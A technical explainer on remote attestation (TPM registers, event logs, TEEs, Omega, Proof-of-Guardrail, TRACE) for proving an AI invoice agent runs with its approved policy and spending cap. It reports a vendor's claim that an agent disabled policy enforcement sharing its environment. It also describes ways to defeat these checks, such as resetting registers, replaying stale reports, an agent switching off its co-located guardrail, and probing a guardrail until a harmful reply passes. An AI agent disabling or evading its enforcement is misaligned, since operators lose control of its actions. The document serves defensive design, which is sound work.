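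Software can reset some registers without a reboot, however, and the Trusted Computing Group leaves the choice of registers to the specification for each type of machine. PCs reserve register 23 for applications and let software reset it. An attacker with access to the TPM could therefore reset register 23, extend it with `r`, `b` and `c`, and show `P3` while the agent ran with a 500-dollar cap. A register that only a reboot clears is safer but less convenient, because an agent runtime might start ten times between reboots. The register would then contain thirty measurements and no longer equal `P3`.

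### The event log

A register's value doesn't show which measurements produced it. The measuring software therefore also keeps an event log, which lists them in order:

```
runtime   invoice-runtime 2.3     r
bundle    invoice-agent 1.4.0     b
config    combined settings       c
```

The log is an ordinary file or area of memory, so a privileged attacker can edit it. The verifier detects such edits by replaying the log. It starts from zero, applies the extend operation to each entry and compares the result with the register. If the attacker changes `c'` to `c` in the log, the replay gives `P3`, but the register still holds `H(P2 || c')`.

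A successful replay shows only that the log is accurate, and an accurate log can describe a bad configuration. The verifier then compares each entry with a reference value, the measurement that an approved component should produce. It should rely on the hashes and ignore the names beside them, because the register doesn't cover the names. The replay above wouldn't detect someone writing "1.4.0" next to the hash of version 1.2.0.

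### A signed report

The verifier can't simply ask the machine for its register values, since a compromised machine could send false ones. It asks the TPM to sign them:

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The TPM hashes the selected register values together and signs the result with the nonce, using a key that stays under the TPM's protection.
3. The machine sends back the signed report, the register values and the event log.
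4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, confirms that the register values produce the signed hash, replays the log and compares its entries with the reference values.

The TPM signs a hash of the register values because the full set might not fit in its reply. Software must read the values separately, and if something extends a register between the reading and the signing, the values won't match the report. The Trusted Computing Group suggests reading the registers before and after signing, or having the machine compare the values with the report and retry until they match. A verifier that treated every mismatch as an attack would raise false alarms on a busy machine.

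An attacker with full control of the operating system can ask the TPM to sign data, so the TPM restricts the key that signs reports, called the attestation key. Every TPM report begins with a fixed marker. The TPM won't use the attestation key on outside data that begins with the same marker, so an attacker can't write a false report and have the TPM sign it. The Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (March 2026) announced support for attestation keys that use ML-DSA, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers.

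The verifier also needs to know that the attestation key belongs to a real TPM and not to a program imitating one. The chip's manufacturer usually certifies another key in each TPM, called the endorsement key. A certificate authority can encrypt a challenge to the endorsement key, and the TPM will return the answer only if it also holds the attestation key. The authority then certifies the attestation key.

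This shows that the TPM is genuine but not that it belongs to the firm. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The ledger company would similarly need a record of which attestation key belongs to the invoice agent's machine.

The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing an old report, because the old report contains a different number. NixFleet's *Hardware-rooted trust*, a draft design for managing groups of Linux machines, weakens this protection slightly to avoid an extra exchange of messages. Its server sends each nonce in reply to the machine's previous report. A machine could receive a nonce and have its TPM sign a report at 10:00, restart with a modified kernel at 10:05, and still send the 10:00 report at 11:00. Sending the nonce just before the report is due would leave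 much less time for this.

Even a properly timed nonce shows only when the TPM signed the report, not when the runtime took the measurements. If the runtime measured its configuration on Monday and the verifier asks for a report on Friday, the TPM signs Monday's measurement together with Friday's nonce. If someone raised the spending cap on Wednesday and the runtime didn't record the change, the report would still show the hash of the configuration with the 50-dollar cap. The runtime therefore has to extend the register every time it reloads its settings.

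A valid report is good evidence of what the measuring code recorded as loaded, in what order and on which device. But if the runtime has a bug that lets the agent spend twice its cap, its hash will still match the reference value. The hash also won't change if an attacker alters the runtime in memory after launch.

### The roles in RFC 9334

Birkholz and colleagues define separate names for the parties involved, which helps when several companies each do part of the work. For the invoice agent, the roles might be as follows:

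| Role | Task | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence, such as a signed report and log | The machine that runs the agent |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to produce evidence | The TPM's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The firm's build system |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence and issues a signed result | An attestation service |
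| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | The ledger company |

The verifier and the relying party apply different rules. The attestation service might determine that the invoice agent's machine has an approved runtime and configuration. The ledger company then decides what such a machine may do, such as read entries but not delete them. One organization can hold several roles, but if the firm runs both the agent and the verifier, the ledger company still has to trust the firm.

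The evidence can take two routes. In the "passport" model, the agent's machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to the ledger company. In the "background-check" model, the machine sends its evidence to the ledger company, which forwards it to the verifier. A passport can serve many relying parties, but it becomes outdated if the configuration changes after the verifier issues it. A background check can be more current, but the verifier must be available for each check, and the ledger company gets a copy of the evidence, which could include details of the firm's software useful to an attacker.

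### Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture and Keylime

On Linux, a kernel component called the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues the measurements after the kernel starts. IMA hashes files according to a policy, adds each hash to a log and extends register 10. The log's first entry, `boot_aggregate`, is a hash of the registers from the earlier boot stages, which links the log to those earlier measurements.

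Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* includes a sample IMA policy that measures programs when they start, libraries when programs load them, and kernel modules. The verifier repeatedly requests signed reports of register 10 and compares the log with a list of approved file paths and hashes. In the demonstration, an administrator runs a script that isn't on the list. The verifier finds 781 good entries and one unknown file, marks the machine as failed and stops polling it. The script has already run, because IMA records programs under this policy without blocking them.

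The sample policy is a poor fit for many agents. It skips files on overlay file systems, which container software commonly uses to assemble a container's files, so an agent runtime in such a container might leave no entry. It can also miss the code of agent runtimes written in Python or JavaScript, as many are. If an operator starts the agent with `python agent.py`, the policy measures the Python interpreter but not `agent.py`, which the interpreter reads as data.

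An administrator can configure IMA to measure files that programs read, and IMA would then record an edit to the spending cap in the invoice agent's settings file. It still wouldn't record the settings that result when the runtime combines that file with environment variables and defaults. IMA hashes files, so it would miss an environment variable that raised the cap, and the hash of an executable doesn't show which default the runtime used.

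An agent runtime therefore needs an extra step. After combining its settings, it should put them in the canonical form that the equality test uses, hash the result and extend a register with it before starting the agent:

```
live = combine(defaults, policy, input)
extend(register, H(manifest))
extend(register, H(trust.yaml))
extend(register, H(canonical(live)))
compare(live, policy)
lock(live)
start_enforcement_point(live)
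start_agent(live)
```

The register protects the hash of `trust.yaml` better than the ordinary log in Microsoft's proposal does, because an attacker can't remove the hash from the register without a reset.

When the runtime records the settings before comparing them with the signed policy, even a refused launch leaves evidence. If a later launch succeeds, the log will contain both the rejected configuration and the accepted one. The verifier needs a rule for this case. It could accept the log if no entry shows that the agent started with the rejected configuration, but the launcher would then also have to record each agent start.

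The extra step is easy to program with the command described in Arch Linux's *tpm2_pcrextend(1)*, which extends a chosen register with whatever hash the caller supplies. Another program with access to the TPM could therefore record the approved hash `c` while the runtime loaded different settings. Only the launcher should have permission to extend this register, and the verifier should check the launcher's own measurement before relying on anything the launcher recorded.

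### Releasing keys only when the measurements match

The firm can use the record as a gate by withholding something the agent needs until the measurements match. For the invoice agent, the obvious choice is the ledger credential, since the agent can't change any entries without it.

A remote service can hold the credential and release it after the verifier approves a report. Birkholz and colleagues describe the same method for protecting a manufacturer's machine-learning model on its customers' devices. The manufacturer's service sends the model, or its decryption key, only after the device passes attestation.

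The TPM can also control the credential's release locally, through sealing. The firm encrypts the credential so that the TPM will decrypt it only when certain registers hold certain values. If the launcher records the 500-dollar configuration, the register doesn't hold `P3`, so the TPM doesn't decrypt the credential. Sealing works without a network connection, but a remote service makes it easier to withdraw access later.

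NixFleet proposes using one set of register values to protect a machine's signing key, its application secrets and the key to its encrypted disk. On a machine with a modified kernel, the disk would stay locked and start-up would stop at a prompt for a recovery key. The firm would keep that key elsewhere, perhaps on paper in a safe.

Neither method can take back a credential that is already in memory. NixFleet acknowledges that an attacker who gains full control after a successful start can use whatever the TPM has unlocked until the next reboot. The launcher can limit this by extending the register with one more value as soon as it has the credential. The register then no longer holds `P3`, so neither the agent nor an intruder can get the TPM to decrypt the credential again. The launcher should also give the credential to the gateway rather than the agent, so the agent can use the ledger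 but can't copy the credential.

### Reference values that change with every update

Sealing a credential to exact register values causes problems after an update. A routine kernel patch changes the kernel's measurement, so the TPM keeps the credential locked, just as it would in an attack.

The number of acceptable register values also multiplies with each component that has several approved versions. Suppose the firm's machines have 3 approved firmware versions, 4 kernels, 2 runtimes and 5 configurations. If every measurement goes into one register, there are 3 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 120 acceptable final values. A verifier that replays the event log can check each entry separately, so it needs only 3 + 4 + 2 + 5 = 14 reference values. The TPM doesn't read the log when it decrypts a sealed credential, so it can only check the final value.

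NixFleet proposes to calculate the expected values in advance. Its build system specifies which kernel, start-up files and kernel options a machine should use, so it can work out the resulting measurements and sign them. It can't predict the effect of new firmware this way, so an operator has to install the firmware on a test machine, record the new values and raise a version number by hand. If the operator forgets, the server flags every updated machine of that type.

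The draft appears to contradict itself on how the server should handle a mismatch. The server is supposed to treat a mismatch with a valid signature as non-malicious drift, and an invalid signature as grounds for immediate quarantine. But the machine signs its report with a key that the TPM won't use when the registers don't match, so a machine with a modified kernel couldn't produce the validly signed report that would count as drift. Using a separate attestation key that works in any state would solve this.

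Floor bundles permit any stricter setting, so the firm can't list a hash for every permitted value, such as every spending cap below 50 dollars. The machine can instead send the combined settings along with the log. The verifier hashes them, confirms that the hash matches the log entry for the configuration, and runs the conformance test itself. This fits RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.), which allows reference values to define a range as well as an exact match.

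Recording a program's signer instead of its hash also reduces the number of reference values, because an update from the same publisher needs no new value. Keylime can check files this way, but its documentation warns that signatures don't prevent someone from replacing a file with an older signed version. The Trusted Computing Group recommends recording both the signer and the hash when a firm may need to reject one faulty release.

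A firm can avoid encrypting a sealed credential again on every machine after each update by sealing it to a public key instead of fixed register values. With each update, the firm signs a policy containing the new expected values and sends it to the machines. At start-up, the launcher passes the signed policy to the TPM, which decrypts the credential if the firm's signature is valid and the values match its registers.

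But the old signed values remain valid, so an attacker could restore June's software, configuration and signed values together, and the TPM would release the credential. The firm can prevent this by having each signed policy set a limit on a hardware counter. June's policy might require the counter to be at most 7, and September's at most 8. After the firm raises the counter to 8, June's policy fails. The TPM checks the counter itself before it decrypts the credential, so an attacker can't skip the check by replacing the policy loader.

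## Attesting agents and their policies to an outside party

The ledger company doesn't control the machine that runs the invoice agent. A TPM report can show what that machine recorded at start-up, but the machine's administrator can still read and change the runtime's memory afterwards. A trusted execution environment (TEE) makes this harder. It is an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the hypervisor, which runs virtual machines. The hardware also hashes the code first loaded into the TEE and signs a report of the hash.

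With a valid report, the ledger company can trust the processor's manufacturer, or in some cases the cloud provider, rather than the firm to establish which runtime is in use. It also needs to know which hash to expect, which it could learn by compiling published source code or asking an auditor who has reviewed the code. The report can also include a public key generated inside the TEE, which lets the ledger company send messages that only that runtime can read. Another agent could run the same check before sharing data with the invoice agent.

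The hardware hashes only what is present at launch. The attestation report covers a policy that arrives later only if code already inside the TEE hashes the policy and adds the result. Published systems differ mainly in what they add after launch.

### Omega

Omega, the system that researchers in Munich and Lisbon describe in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, which is a TEE large enough to hold an operating system. It uses a feature of AMD processors that divides such a machine into privilege levels:

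| Level | What runs there |
|---|---|
| Highest | The trusted monitor, a small program that contains a virtual TPM |
| Middle | The platform software, and an orchestrator that starts agents and enforces their policies |
| Lowest | The agents and the language model |

Software at a lower level can't write to a higher level's memory, so an agent can't alter the virtual TPM's records. Agents have no direct network access, and the orchestrator checks each tool call against the policy before passing it on.

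Start-up proceeds from the top level down:

1. The processor hashes the trusted monitor before the virtual machine starts, and this hash appears in the hardware's signed report.
2. The monitor loads the firmware, and the firmware loads the kernel with the platform software. Omega extends a hash of each into the virtual TPM.
3. Omega compares these hashes with reference values stored in the monitor and stops if they differ.
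4. The platform software verifies the graphics processor's own attestation and opens an encrypted connection to it.

A virtual TPM is ordinarily only as trustworthy as the host that provides it, but here its code is part of the monitor, which the hardware has hashed. A kernel update requires new reference values inside the monitor. These change the monitor's hash, so customers need the new hash after every kernel update.

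A customer attests this platform once, before sending any work. The hardware report includes the customer's nonce, a hash of the graphics processor's report and a hash of a fresh public key. The customer and Omega then use that key to agree on a secret for encrypting later requests.

Each request produces a second report. The first time a customer uses an application, Omega fetches its code, model and policy from a registry, hashes them and keeps the hashes in protected memory. When a task finishes, Omega hashes the input, the customer's own policy and the result, and returns the report, which combines the new hashes with the stored ones and a new nonce. In this method, called differential attestation, Omega hashes only the new parts each time.

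Omega's policies can restrict a tool's arguments, limit how often the agent calls it, or require the user's permission. If a customer's policy capped payments at 500 dollars instead of 50, its hash in the report would be different, as it would if the application's provider published a looser policy and Omega loaded it. But the paper's list of hashed items has no entry for the combined settings, so an environment variable could change how the orchestrator applied the cap without changing anything on that list. Omega makes this less likely by taking the customer's policy from the request instead of a file on the machine.

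A customer can refuse to send work to the wrong platform. But the second report, which shows which agent, model and provider policy handled the work, arrives only with the result, so it can't prevent a bad payment.

Omega's threat model gives the attacker control of the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the network and the storage. Omega treats models, tools and other agents as untrusted until it has measured them. After that, it assumes that each component behaves as its measurement implies, and it doesn't defend against later compromise. The threat model also excludes physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing and similar clues) and denial of service.

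A proof made with Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, shows that a customer who accepts a report has a result from a genuine Omega instance. The proof covers a model of the protocol, not Omega's code, and assumes that the hardware's reports are correct.

The researchers tested performance on a prototype that lacked an important part of the design, the isolation between privilege levels, and they ran it without the verified start-up sequence. The tests therefore can't show that the isolation works. The researchers estimated separately that switching between levels would add at most 0.03 percent overhead to a task, which is probably right.

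The test server had two 96-core AMD processors and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. Agents using a small Llama model worked through tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of website chores, with two of its six sites left out. Each turn took 5 to 20 percent less time than with a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent. It took 36 percent longer on average than with ordinary containers, which don't protect the agent from the host. These figures exclude the time spent on hashing, which the researchers measured separately:

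| What Omega attests | Time |
|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 seconds |
| Model | 15.6 seconds |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds |
| Input and output | About 0.2 seconds |

If no results were stored, attestation would add about 26 seconds to the invoice agent's first task. Later tasks could reuse the first three results, so attestation would add only 0.2 seconds to each, a small delay for an agent that works all day.

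### Proof-of-Guardrail

Omega's customer needs to know which hash to expect for the agent. A developer who offers an agent to the public may not want to reveal that much, because the system prompt and code are often what the developer is selling. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, proposes attesting only the guardrail, a program that checks an agent's messages and tool calls and can block them.

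The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program and loads the two into a TEE. The hardware hashes them, and only afterwards does the wrapper load the private agent. For each question, the system works as follows:

```
m      = measurement(wrapper, guardrail)
reply  = wrapper(question, private agent)
d      = Hash(question, reply)
report = Sign(m, d)
```

The user builds the wrapper from its source code to find the expected `m`, hashes the question and reply to get `d`, and checks the signature. The user doesn't need the developer's help and never sees the agent.

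Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. The measured image contains a Linux kernel, the supporting software and a start-up script. The script starts a local proxy and makes it the only model OpenClaw can use. All inputs, tool calls and replies pass through the proxy, which applies the guardrail.

The models run elsewhere. The proxy sends the agent's requests to GPT-5.1 over the internet, and one of the two guardrails tested, Llama Guard 3, runs on servers reached through a company called OpenRouter. The report can therefore show that the wrapper sent a reply to be checked by Llama Guard, but not which model OpenRouter ran. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

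They also put the agent on the messaging service Telegram, where users could ask it to attest an answer. This version leaves the question out of `d`. If the invoice agent replied "Yes, pay it", the report would be valid beside any question, including one somebody else asked last week. Including the question in `d` fixes most of this. If the user also adds a random number to the question, that number serves as a nonce.

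In simulated attacks, verification caught all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, and all 100 changes each to the report and the reply. Anything else would have meant a broken hash or signature, so the delays are more informative:

| Task | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds | 30% |
| Reply, first data set | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds | 38% |
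| Fact check with Loki | 15.96 seconds | 20.41 seconds | 28% |
| Reply, second data set | 1.93 seconds | 2.41 seconds | 25% |

The paper gives an average increase of 34 percent, although these four figures average 30. Creating a report takes another 0.1 seconds, and verifying it takes 5 milliseconds. People chatting with an agent would hardly notice most of this.

The cost could matter more. Nitro keeps the whole image in memory, so the experiment needed a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small machine that can run OpenClaw normally. Over 30 days that is about $138 instead of $7.50, a difference that might matter to a hobbyist but not to a bank.

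Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise the attestation as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard missed 46 percent of the unsafe text, and 41 percent of what it flagged was safe. A dishonest developer can also privately test harmful replies against the public guardrail until one gets through, and that reply will still have a valid report.

A more basic problem is that the unmeasured agent runs inside the same TEE as the guardrail. If a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent run commands there, the agent might switch off the guardrail without changing the attestation report. This is a realistic concern because OpenClaw exists largely to run commands. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text prompts, which would make the system safer but exclude many useful agents.

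A changed setting may not affect the report, depending on where the developer put it. If the invoice agent's 50-dollar cap were part of the guardrail's configuration in the measured image, raising it would change `m`. If the cap were in the private agent, the developer could raise it to 500 dollars and users would see no difference. The wrapper could add a hash of the private agent to each report. Returning users could then tell that the agent had changed, but not what it contained.

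### TRACE

Omega and Proof-of-Guardrail produce different reports, and a ledger company with a hundred customers wouldn't want to write a hundred verifiers. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed common format. OPAQUE, a confidential computing software company, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE to the foundation. The announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later reported that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mention of the coalition.

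The first public version, *TRACE v0.1*, is a draft from June 2026 that may change incompatibly before version 1.0. A shortened record for the invoice agent might look like this:

```json
{
  "subject": "spiffe://example.com/agent/invoices",
  "model": {"weights_digest": "sha256:a3f8..."},
  "runtime": {"platform": "amd-sev-snp",
              "measurement": "sha384:c9e4..."},
  "policy": {"bundle_hash": "sha256:b2c3...",
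             "enforcement_mode": "enforce",
             "version": "1.4.0"},
  "tool_transcript": {"hash": "sha256:d4e5...", "call_count": 3},
  "appraisal": {"status": "affirming"}
}
```

The record combines a hardware measurement of the runtime with a hash of the policy and a hash of the agent's tool calls. The `appraisal` field holds a verifier's judgement. The ledger company should check `enforcement_mode` as well as `bundle_hash`, because the policy's hash is the same even if the runtime only logs violations and lets them through.

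Some fields in a record can be stronger evidence than others. The sample record in the TRACE project's documentation gives a hash of the weights of an Anthropic model. A runtime that holds a model's weights can compute such a hash, but one that calls a hosted model has to copy the value from the provider. The sample also has an issue time in June 2025, a year before the date in its registry address, so a verifier with an age limit should reject it. The early issue time is presumably a mistake in the example, but it shows that even a well-formed record needs checking.

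The project's reference program is a gateway between an agent and its tools, which communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. According to *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, the gateway's documentation, `bundle_hash` covers the Cedar policy files loaded at start-up. A directory entry for the same program, *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, adds that the gateway also measures its code and configuration before it accepts traffic, and that reloading the policy triggers a new attestation. An edited configuration file should therefore change the evidence. An environment variable would change it only if the gateway hashed its settings after combining those from the file and the environment.

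A TRACE record describes a run, so it can't list tool calls until the agent has made them. If the record shows that June's 500-dollar policy governed the invoice agent, the ledger company can dispute the payments and refuse the agent access next time, but it can't use the record to stop payments already made. The gateway blocks individual calls that its policy forbids, but June's policy would allow a 500-dollar payment. To stop the agent in advance, the ledger company has to request an attestation before the first call and withhold access until the policy hash matches the policy it expects.

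A single check when the agent connects may not be enough. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) explains that the July 2026 version of MCP dropped the opening handshake and the session identifier, so consecutive requests can go to different copies of a server. If a firm runs four copies of a gateway and a customer has attested only one, the next request might reach an unattested copy. The customer could attest all four, or the firm could give the copies a shared key that only an attested copy can obtain.

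### What the reports cover

The three systems measure different things:

| Object | Omega | Proof-of-Guardrail | TRACE and its gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's own code or prompt | Yes | No | No separate field in the sample record |
| Policy text | The provider's and the customer's | The guardrail's configuration | The policy bundle |
| Combined settings | Not listed | Not listed | Configuration at start-up |
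| Model | Weights and add-on weights | No | A field for the weights' hash |
| Input and output | Both | Both, or only the output | Tool calls |

Omega covers the most, partly because it runs the model itself. It suits a customer who wants to know exactly what produced a result, but everyone involved must register their components. Proof-of-Guardrail requires much less of the developer but also proves much less. The row on combined settings matters most to the ledger company, which cares about the spending cap and hardly at all about the model, but coverage is weakest there.

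As with a TPM, the runtime can close this gap by recording a hash of its combined settings. TEE reports have a field for data supplied by the software inside, which the runtime could fill like this:

```
data = H(nonce || H(public key) || H(manifest) || H(canonical(live)))
```

If an environment variable raised the cap to 500 dollars, `data` would change. If the firm also sent the settings themselves, the ledger company could run the conformance test.

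The runtime still has to produce a new report whenever its settings change, and the ledger company has to ask for it. MITRE's draft *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* tries to standardize such repeated checks. It describes attestation at launch as well established but continuous attestation as "largely undefined".

### Records of single actions

The ledger company may also want evidence about a particular payment. Agents commonly keep signed logs of their actions, but these logs have an obvious weakness, since the software that acts also writes them. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes a way to connect such logs to hardware reports. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the body that publishes internet standards. The draft is one person's informational proposal, not an adopted standard, and Sokolov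 asks the relevant working group whether existing mechanisms already cover the idea.

The draft calls each record an action evidence package. The package contains hashes of the authority for the action, the action itself, its outcome and the platform's evidence. It can link to the previous record. For the invoice agent, the authority might be a signed instruction to pay one supplier up to 50 dollars by Friday.

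In the simplest arrangement, the recorder runs alongside the agent runtime. An intruder who took over both could pay 500 dollars and sign a record of a 50-dollar payment. The signature would be genuine, but it would show only that the recorder's key was used, not what software used it. RFC 9334 allows the recorder and the runtime to share a machine, but Sokolov points out that the record remains a self-report until it is bound to platform evidence that a verifier has appraised independently.

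The record and the hardware report must each be bound to the other. If the record only contains a hash of the report, an attacker can write a false record that refers to a genuine report. The report must also cover a hash of the outcome, so that changing the outcome afterwards breaks the match. The platform must also measure the recorder and its signing key.

Even with these measures, a faulty recorder could supply the wrong outcome from the start, and every hash would still match. Sokolov acknowledges that the binding doesn't turn a reported outcome into an observed one. The ledger company's own record of the money it received is better evidence of the payment than anything the agent's machine can sign.

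Sokolov tested the platform half of the scheme with a software TPM and Veraison, an open-source verifier. Veraison accepted a report that covered the expected outcome, and rejected one with a different outcome and one with an altered byte. But the unmodified TPM component never compared the nonce in the report with the nonce for the session, so it could have accepted an old report as new. A firm that adopts a verifier should send it an old report and confirm that the verifier rejects it.

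The test also put the outcome's hash in a register and compared the register with a fixed reference value. A real verifier would then need a new reference value for every payment. Sokolov avoided this in a smaller check by placing the hash beside the nonce in the signed report.

Sokolov also separates the verifier's judgement of the platform from the decision about the action. An approved runtime with the right settings might submit the same 20-dollar invoice twice. Both attestations would pass, and the ledger company would still have to notice the repeated identifier and refuse the second payment.

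### Withholding a model until attestation succeeds

The ledger company could withhold its credential until attestation succeeds, and a model's builder can withhold the model's weights in the same way. Weight Custody Manifests, a proposed format for this, haven't reached version 1.0. Siddique, who works for OPAQUE, also wrote the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (September 2026), which gives the example of an enterprise that wants to run a confidential model on its own machines. The model's builder will allow this as long as only an approved serving program can use the weights.

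The enterprise receives the weights in encrypted form. A signed manifest identifies them and lists the acceptable measurements of the serving program, and a separate service, the key broker, holds the decryption key. The release works as follows:

1. The broker sends the serving program a challenge that works only once.
2. The program, running in a TEE, returns a report that covers the challenge and a fresh public key. The manifest can require a report from the graphics processor too.
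3. The broker checks the report, the measurements and any revocations against the manifest.
4. If everything passes, the broker encrypts the model's key to the public key in the report.

The last step prevents a relay attack. An intruder might forward the challenge to an approved machine and pass that machine's report back to the broker, but would receive a key that only the approved machine can decrypt.

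The broker must also be configured in advance to accept a particular manifest, just as Microsoft's loader must be configured to trust particular publishers. Otherwise, an intruder could sign a new manifest that approves a modified serving program.

In Siddique's software example, the broker released a key for the approved measurement and refused when one measurement changed. The evidence was synthetic and the key was a placeholder, so the example tests the broker's logic but not the hardware protection or the encrypted delivery. All 91 cases in the project's own test suite passed, but the suite has similar limits and doesn't cover cryptographic checks of graphics processors.

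The check happens before the agent's first request to the model, so if it fails, the agent has no model to call. But the gate covers only what the manifest lists. The invoice agent could have a 500-dollar cap and still use the model, as long as the serving program was the approved one. To check the cap as well, the ledger company would need its own gate, with the agent's settings in the report. An approved program could also include a function that exports the weights, and the approval would cover that function too.

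The serving program must renew its authorization at set intervals or stop and erase the key. With hourly renewal, a builder who withdrew approval at 10:05 could expect the model to keep running until about 11:00. The builder still depends on the serving program to keep accurate time and erase the key. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's article, changing a status in a Python program doesn't prove that the key has left memory.

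## What the check can show when the runtime is compromised

Suppose an attacker replaces the invoice agent's runtime with a modified copy that raises the spending cap to 500 dollars and skips the start-up check. The modified copy can still report that the check passed, because the same program loads the settings and writes the report. Signing the report doesn't solve the problem:

```
sound runtime      uses a cap of 50     signs H(cap = 50)
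modified runtime   uses a cap of 500    signs H(cap = 50)
```

The original and modified runtimes sign the same value, so nobody can tell them apart by examining the report. The signature shows that somebody used the runtime's key, and a nonce would show that they used it recently. Moving the key into a TPM would stop the attacker from copying it to another machine, but the modified runtime could still send the TPM the approved hash to record.

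The report becomes useful when something else measures the runtime before it starts. An earlier boot stage, or the processor in the case of a TEE, hashes the runtime's program, and the modified copy produces a different hash. If the hash is the approved one, the verifier can rely on what the runtime reports about its own settings, provided that:

- the code that hashed the runtime was sound and ran first
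- the approved runtime really hashes the settings it uses
- nobody has altered the runtime or its settings since then
- only genuine hardware can sign a valid report

An attacker can defeat the report by breaking any one of these conditions. Stealing the publisher's key leaves all four intact, because the runtime then accurately reports a bad policy.

### Eight kinds of compromise

The table compares four ways to perform the check. The separate local process runs on the same machine as the runtime, under its own user account, and checks the runtime before starting it. "Prevented" means the attack fails or the agent doesn't start. "Detectable" means the evidence differs from what the checker expects, and "invisible" means the evidence looks the same as after a sound start.

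| Compromise | Runtime checks itself | Separate local process | TPM and remote verifier | TEE and remote verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the runtime before it starts | Invisible | Prevented if the process hashes the runtime first and the attacker can't alter the process | Detectable if a sound earlier stage measures the runtime | Detectable if the hardware, or code it has measured, hashes the runtime |
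| The approved runtime has an exploitable fault | Invisible | Invisible at start-up | Invisible until the verifier stops accepting that version | Invisible until the verifier stops accepting that version |
| Someone alters the runtime in memory after launch | Invisible | Detectable if the process also monitors the runtime and the kernel is sound | Invisible to start-up measurements | Prevented if the attacker controls only the host; invisible if the attacker exploits the runtime |
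| A thief signs a bundle with the publisher's key | Prevented if an intact lockfile expects another bundle | Prevented if the process has its own record of the expected bundle | Detectable if the verifier lists exact bundles | Detectable if the report covers the bundle and the verifier lists exact ones |
| Someone rewrites `trust.yaml` | Detectable if someone compares the logged hash with a protected copy | Prevented if the process uses its own protected copy | Detectable if the launcher measures the file | Detectable if the report covers the file |
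| An attacker controls the host's operating system | Invisible | Invisible | Detectable if the change came before boot and the TPM is a separate chip; otherwise invisible | Prevented from altering the runtime if the TEE is sound |
| An attacker can forge TEE reports | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected if the TPM is outside the TEE | Invisible unless a fix exists and the verifier requires it |
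| An authorized person signs a harmful policy | Invisible | Invisible | Detectable if the verifier applies limits of its own | Detectable if the verifier applies limits of its own |

A detectable problem stops the agent only if the verifier withholds something the agent needs, such as the ledger credential.

Exploitable faults are hard for any checker to catch because the faulty version is the approved one. Once somebody reports the fault, the verifier can remove that version's hash from its approved list, and machines that haven't updated will fail the check. Until then, an attacker who knows about the fault can exploit it on a machine that passes every check.

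### Separating the check from the agent

A separate process is a better checker than the runtime only if the agent can't interfere with it. Jozu, a security vendor, says an agent in its early tests disabled policy enforcement that ran in the same environment (Help Net Security, *Jozu Agent Guard targets AI agents that evade controls*).

Giving the checker its own user account lets the operating system stop the agent from shutting the checker down or editing its files. NemoClaw separates its gateway from the agent this way, except when both have to share one account. Even with separate accounts, NVIDIA makes the gateway's access token available to shells in the sandbox so that they can use the gateway locally. The agent can therefore send the gateway any command the token permits. If one of those commands could loosen the policy, the separate account would offer little protection.

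Separate accounts also depend on the kernel, which the agent and the checker share. NVIDIA removes compilers from the sandbox image, partly because an agent could use one to build an attack on the kernel. An operator who lets the agent install packages may give it a compiler again.

Moving the enforcement point to another machine removes the shared kernel. If the firm runs the network proxy on a separate server, an attacker with full control of the agent's machine still can't reach a third host, as long as the agent's machine has no other route to the network. The firm must then maintain a second machine, and the agent stops working whenever that machine fails.

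The ledger company can also enforce the cap itself by refusing payments once the agent's total reaches 50 dollars. That limit holds whatever the agent's runtime reports, so the ledger company no longer needs evidence about the cap. It would still need evidence about the approval rule, because a deletion request looks the same whether or not a person approved it. The firm could provide that evidence by having the person sign each approval with a key that isn't stored on the agent's machine.

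### Attacks on a running program

Start-up evidence describes the program that the machine loaded. Kil's 2008 dissertation, *Mechanisms for Protecting Software Integrity in Networked Systems*, explains why hashing can't cover the program once it is running. A program's code should stay the same, so it has one correct hash, but its variables change constantly, and no list of hashes could include every legitimate state. An attacker who exploits a fault may change only the variables, and the hash from start-up will still match.

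Kil's system, ReDAS, instead checks rules that should hold whatever the program is doing. Some rules concern the program's structure, such as that when a function finishes, the program should continue from the instruction just after the call. Others concern data, such as that a certain variable must always equal 7. For the invoice agent, a rule could require the cap in memory to equal 50.

ReDAS works in four steps:

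1. Before deployment, its tools derive the structural rules from the program and learn the data rules by running the program many times.
2. Each time the running program asks the kernel to do something, such as read a file or send data, ReDAS pauses the request and checks the rules.
3. If a rule fails, ReDAS records the program and the rule, then extends a TPM register with a hash of the record.
4. A remote verifier requests the record and a signed report of the register.

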